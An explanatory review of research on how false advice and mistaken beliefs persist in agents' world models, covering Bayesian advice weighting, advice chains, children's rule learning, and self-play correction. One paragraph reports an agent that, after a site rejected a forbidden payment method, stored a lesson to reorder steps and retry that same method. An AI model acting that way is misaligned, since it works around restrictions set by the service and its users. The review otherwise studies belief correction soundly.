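About 11 per cent of the human messages contained an error. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the model that received it both never touched green blocks in their first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average over the same period. This single example shows that a false warning can have this effect, but not how often it does.

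The people had at least read in their instructions that messages might contain mistakes. The model has no equivalent, because P(L | T) assumes that the adviser knows the true rules. One way to allow for mistakes would be to replace it with

(1 − e) × P(L | adviser believes T) + e × P(L | adviser is mistaken)

where e is the probability of a mistake. Suppose e is 0.1, and a mistaken adviser is ten times as likely to write "yellow kills you" as one who correctly believes that yellow is harmless. The advice would then favour the deadly rule by about 95 to 1 instead of 200 to 1. The agent would still mostly believe it, but more of its programs would keep yellow harmless.

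Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs a way to judge the reliability of advice. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that lets agents judge several advisers by how often each one's past answers proved correct. In the video-game experiment, players received each message from a randomly chosen stranger, so they had no track record to use. Even a regular adviser gains no record from a warning that everybody obeys, because nobody finds out whether it was true.

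### Passing advice down a chain

The researchers also tested whether knowledge could build up over ten generations of agents. In each game, each agent played for two lives and wrote advice for the next one. To write the advice, the agent gave its best program to the language model and sampled a message.

Later generations did better than the first in eight of the ten games, and the first generation had already mastered the other two. But in two of the eight, a generation sometimes did worse than the one before it, which can happen even when the messages passed between players contain nothing false. One of these games has two good strategies, and a message may describe only one, which steers the next player away from the other. In the other game, a single wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, so a player with only two lives can fail even if it knows the rules.

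A false warning could also pass down such a chain. An agent that obeys it never touches the block, so its best program still contains the rule that the block is deadly, and it repeats the warning in its own advice. If each later player has a 5 per cent chance of touching the block by accident and discovering the truth, the warning has a 63 per cent chance of surviving all nine. The tenth would then receive a warning that nine players appear to have confirmed, although none of them tested it. Colas and colleagues suggest learning from several teachers, which would help only if some of them got their information from outside the chain.

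### Why false warnings last

Acting on false encouragement usually reveals the error. If the neighbour wrongly says that the road is open, the forager walks there and finds the barrier. But if the neighbour wrongly says that it is blocked, the forager stays away and has no reason to stop believing it.

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, analysed an experiment in which children could test a false rule only by following it. A hundred children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. The experimenters told them that each key opened the box of the same colour, but this was true only of the red box. To open a box, the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box. Following the false rule led to failures, and 66 per cent of the children went on to open all five boxes. Only 15 per cent later applied the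 true rule to new boxes, so most children stopped following the false rule without working out the true one.

The children often retried a key that had just failed. Qin and colleagues model this with ρ, the probability a child assigns to the right key working on any one attempt. If a rule predicted that the key would work, each failure multiplies the child's odds on that rule by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9, two failures cut the odds to a hundredth of their starting value, but with ρ = 0.5, only to a quarter. A child who blames the lock therefore holds on to a false rule for longer. The version of the model that best fitted the children's behaviour included both this doubt about the lock and a way to invent new rules.

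With a warning, there are no failures to explain away. In the agent that Colas and colleagues built, three parts of the design combine to keep it from the evidence:

- The planner simulates each plan in the best program. A plan that loses the game scores −100, while progress towards the current goal adds at most 1, so the agent rejects any plan in which it expects to touch a deadly block.
- The agent does have a form of curiosity, but this depends on disagreement among its programs. If 15 of the 20 agree about yellow, touching it has an exploration value of 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. If 18 agree that it kills, the value falls to 0.1, and if all 20 agree, it is 0.
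- Twenty programs can't represent a small doubt well. If the agent should give a 2 per cent chance to yellow being harmless, an average of only 0.4 of its programs will contain that rule.

As with the imagined trips on the mountain road, simulating more plans adds no evidence, because the player dies in every simulation that touches yellow.

An agent can also become too cautious without bad advice. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* describes a 2015 model of foxes that learn whether to dig up burrows, which may contain a rabbit or a dangerous badger. Foxes that stop digging learn much less about how dangerous their surroundings are, so a few unlucky digs were enough to make some too cautious. In one version, 8.8 per cent of the foxes ended up too cautious and 4.5 per cent not cautious enough.

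Language-model agents that keep written notes have the same problem. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with blocks to stack and hills to climb. One agent wrongly recorded that its command for placing blocks was unreliable for stacking and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief from its files, the agent built significantly taller towers over five one-hour runs. Another agent had recorded that a rock could not be placed, but later tried again from a higher position and succeeded.

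The second agent's retry fixed the mistake with little effort. The first agent could have retried at any time, but its notes gave it no reason to. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls a related failure the "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent makes a mistake and then stores a lesson that recommends it. In the paper's example, a site rejects a forbidden payment method, and the agent decides to reorder the steps and try the same method again. The paper proposes having other models write the lessons and storing only those that every reviewer accepts.

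### When to check a warning

Suppose the neighbour says that a road is blocked, and there is a 20 per cent chance that she is wrong. If the road is open, it saves the forager 4 steps on every trip. If it is blocked, going to look costs her 2 steps once. Over n trips, including the one on which she checks, the expected gain from checking is

0.2 × 4n − 0.8 × 2 = 0.8n − 1.6

With one trip left she should expect to lose 0.8 steps by checking. At two trips she breaks even, and with ten she gains 6.4. More generally, if q is the chance that the warning is false, s the saving per trip and c the cost of a failed check, checking pays once the number of trips exceeds

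(1 − q)c / (qs)

If the neighbour were wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the forager would need at least 25 trips to justify a look.

An agent that considers only its next trip will therefore never check this road and will always go the long way. To have a reason to check, it must also count how much the information would help on later trips. Dyna's exploration bonus does this crudely, since it doesn't account for warnings.

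The answer changes if a failed check is fatal. The forager would then lose all her remaining trips, not 2 steps. Suppose each trip is worth 20 steps to her even by the long route. The expected gain from checking is now

0.2 × 4n − 0.8 × 20n = −15.2n

More trips no longer favour checking, because they increase her possible loss faster than her possible gain. Checking is worthwhile only if 4q is greater than 20(1 − q), so she would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that the warning was false. Until then, she should obey the warning, possibly for the rest of her life, even though it may well be wrong.

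Most games researchers use are closer to the first case, because a player who dies loses one life out of several. The agent that avoided green blocks could have used one of its lives to test the warning early on. An agent in charge of a real pumping station usually can't do that, so it should look for a safer way to test a warning.

### Correcting a world model in words

Advice can repair a world model as well as damage it, depending on whether the advice is true. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents world models designed to be corrected through language. In one example, a robot handles objects in a room. If a person adds the fact that the floor is slippery to the robot's world model, the robot can revise its policy for every task. Without a world model shared across tasks, the person would have to correct each policy separately.

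The idea was tested in a game on a 10-by-10 grid, where the player has to collect a message and deliver it to a goal without touching an enemy. A manual describes each character, for example as a plane that flees from the player and carries the message. The world model reads the manual and matches each character on the grid to the sentence about it, then uses the rest of that sentence to predict how the character moves and what happens when the player touches it.

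The researchers then trained policies for new games without letting the policies play them. Each policy practised in a world model and learned from an expert who suggested better actions. The table gives average scores in the real games, where a perfect score is 1.5 and touching the enemy subtracts 1.

| What was new in the test games | World model without the manual | World model with the manual |
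|---|---|---|
| The combination of characters | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| The characters' roles or movements | −0.41 | 0.96 |
| Both | −0.21 | 0.62 |

The manual helped most when familiar characters behaved in new ways, because a model without it predicted they would behave as before. According to the paper, its agent earned three to four times as much reward as the agent without text in the hardest setting. But the agent without text averaged a negative reward there, so the ratio means little, and the difference of 0.83 points is a better measure.

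An agent can form a false world model from an accurate manual if the model connects a sentence to the wrong character. This happened often with a standard Transformer, the usual design for language models. In the hardest games, 50 per cent of the rewards and penalties it predicted were right, compared with 70 per cent for the researchers' design and 15 per cent for a model without text.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the agent should show a person its imagined plan before acting. This would expose many mistakes, including misread sentences. If the plan avoids a road that the reviewer knows is open, she can correct the model with one sentence. But a reviewer who believes the false report will see nothing wrong with the detour. The experiment didn't test this, because it used correct game manuals instead of human feedback.

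### Showing the model instead of telling it

People can also shape a world model with demonstrations. In *Agent-Centric Human Demonstrations Train World Models*, Staley, Goel and colleagues (2024) let a person take over a DreamerV3 agent early in its training and play with a game controller. Nine to eighteen minutes of play gave 3,000 to 6,000 steps. The world model trained on these steps along with the agent's own. The policy trained in imagined rollouts that began from places the person had reached, but it never copied the person's actions.

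In PinPad5, the agent has to step on five coloured pads in the right order and gets no reward until it has finished. Agents with demonstrations reached half the maximum reward 6.6 times faster than ordinary DreamerV3, taking about 60,000 steps on average instead of 400,000. In MemoryMaze, where the agent has to find coloured targets, they reached 90 per cent of the maximum 4.0 times faster.

The paper combines these results and claims that its method reached 90 per cent of maximum reward four to six times faster. That holds only for MemoryMaze, at the lower end of the range, and "maximum" there means the best result of any tested method. In PinPad5, ordinary DreamerV3 never reached 90 per cent within the 400,000 training steps, so no ratio can be calculated. The demonstrations still clearly helped, although an agent that only imitated them earned no reward.

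The environment produced every result in the demonstrations, as it did in Dreamer 4's recordings, so a demonstration can't be false in the way that a warning can. Staley and colleagues argue that their method should therefore tolerate clumsy demonstrations, but they didn't test this, and they gave the demonstrations themselves. Demonstrations can still mislead by leaving things out. A person who believes a road is blocked will never walk down it, so the world model has to predict what is there without a demonstration of it.

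### When imagination can test a report

An agent can test a report by imagining what else should be true if the report is right, then looking for that in the real world or in its own records. Imagining the reported event itself doesn't test the report.

Suppose carts leave fresh tracks at the near end of the road on 90 per cent of days if it is open, and other traffic leaves similar tracks on 10 per cent of days if it is blocked. The forager can look for tracks without going near the barrier. She starts with a 20 per cent chance that the road is open, or odds of 1 to 4. If she sees tracks, the odds rise to 9 to 4, a 69 per cent chance, and walking down the road is worthwhile even for a single trip. If she sees none, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, and she would need more than 18 trips to justify the walk.

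This also helps when the road might be deadly. One set of tracks leaves her below the 83 per cent she needs. She can use her imagination to work out where to find more evidence, although what she imagines is not itself evidence about the road. If an equally good and independent clue, such as smoke from the inn at the far end, also suggests the road is open, the probability rises to 95 per cent and she can go.

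Old records can serve the same purpose. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that writes its world model as a Python program and checks it against every step it has recorded. The agent repairs the program if it fails to reproduce a step, and otherwise uses it to plan, either to win or to try something whose effect is uncertain. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent completed 20 of 25 games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Removing the part that tracks uncertainty lowered its efficiency score from 78 to about 58 per cent. An agent like this could reject a false warning about yellow without risking a life if it had already touched yellow and recorded the result.

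The comparison has to involve something the false belief didn't influence. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small language model to misread "at most 7" as "less than 7". The model then set itself tasks, such as counting the numbers in a list that are at most 7. It wrote a program for each task, ran the program to get the answer, and trained on those of its own solutions that matched that answer. For the list 3, 7, 9 the right answer is 2, but the program counted only numbers below 7 and printed 1.

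Here, running code only repeated the mistake, although it looks like an objective check. In the first round of one run, the program's answer matched the misreading in all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds, the model answered correctly in at most 3 per cent of its attempts at test questions where the misreading mattered. That share rose to between 23 and 58 per cent when a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs instead. The copy was already known to be right, so an ordinary second opinion would probably help less.

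Running code did correct another kind of mistake, the original model's false beliefs about Python itself, such as how it rounds numbers that end in .5. Every run was a real test of these beliefs, because Python's own behaviour determines the right answer. The share of answers that followed these beliefs fell from 61 and 41 per cent to between 4 and 19 per cent.

Giving the model the correct answer did not always correct a false belief. The researchers also taught it to count positions in a list from zero, so it gave the wrong item when asked for, say, the third smallest number. It counted this way in nearly every attempt. Because it trained only on its own solutions that matched the correct answer, it had almost nothing to learn from, and in one run the belief barely changed over six rounds. A game-playing agent has the same problem when all 20 of its programs agree.

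The model also had trouble thinking of useful tests. After some training on correct answers, it began to make a new mistake when the limit was missing from the list. With a limit of 7 and the list 3, 5, 9, for example, it sometimes counted the 9, the next number above the limit. Practice on lists without the limit might have prevented this, so Chauhan and colleagues asked the model with the misreading to write such tasks. None of its 2,061 checkable tasks was of this kind, compared with 27 per cent of the original model's. An agent with a false belief may therefore need someone else to suggest the test as well as supply the answer.
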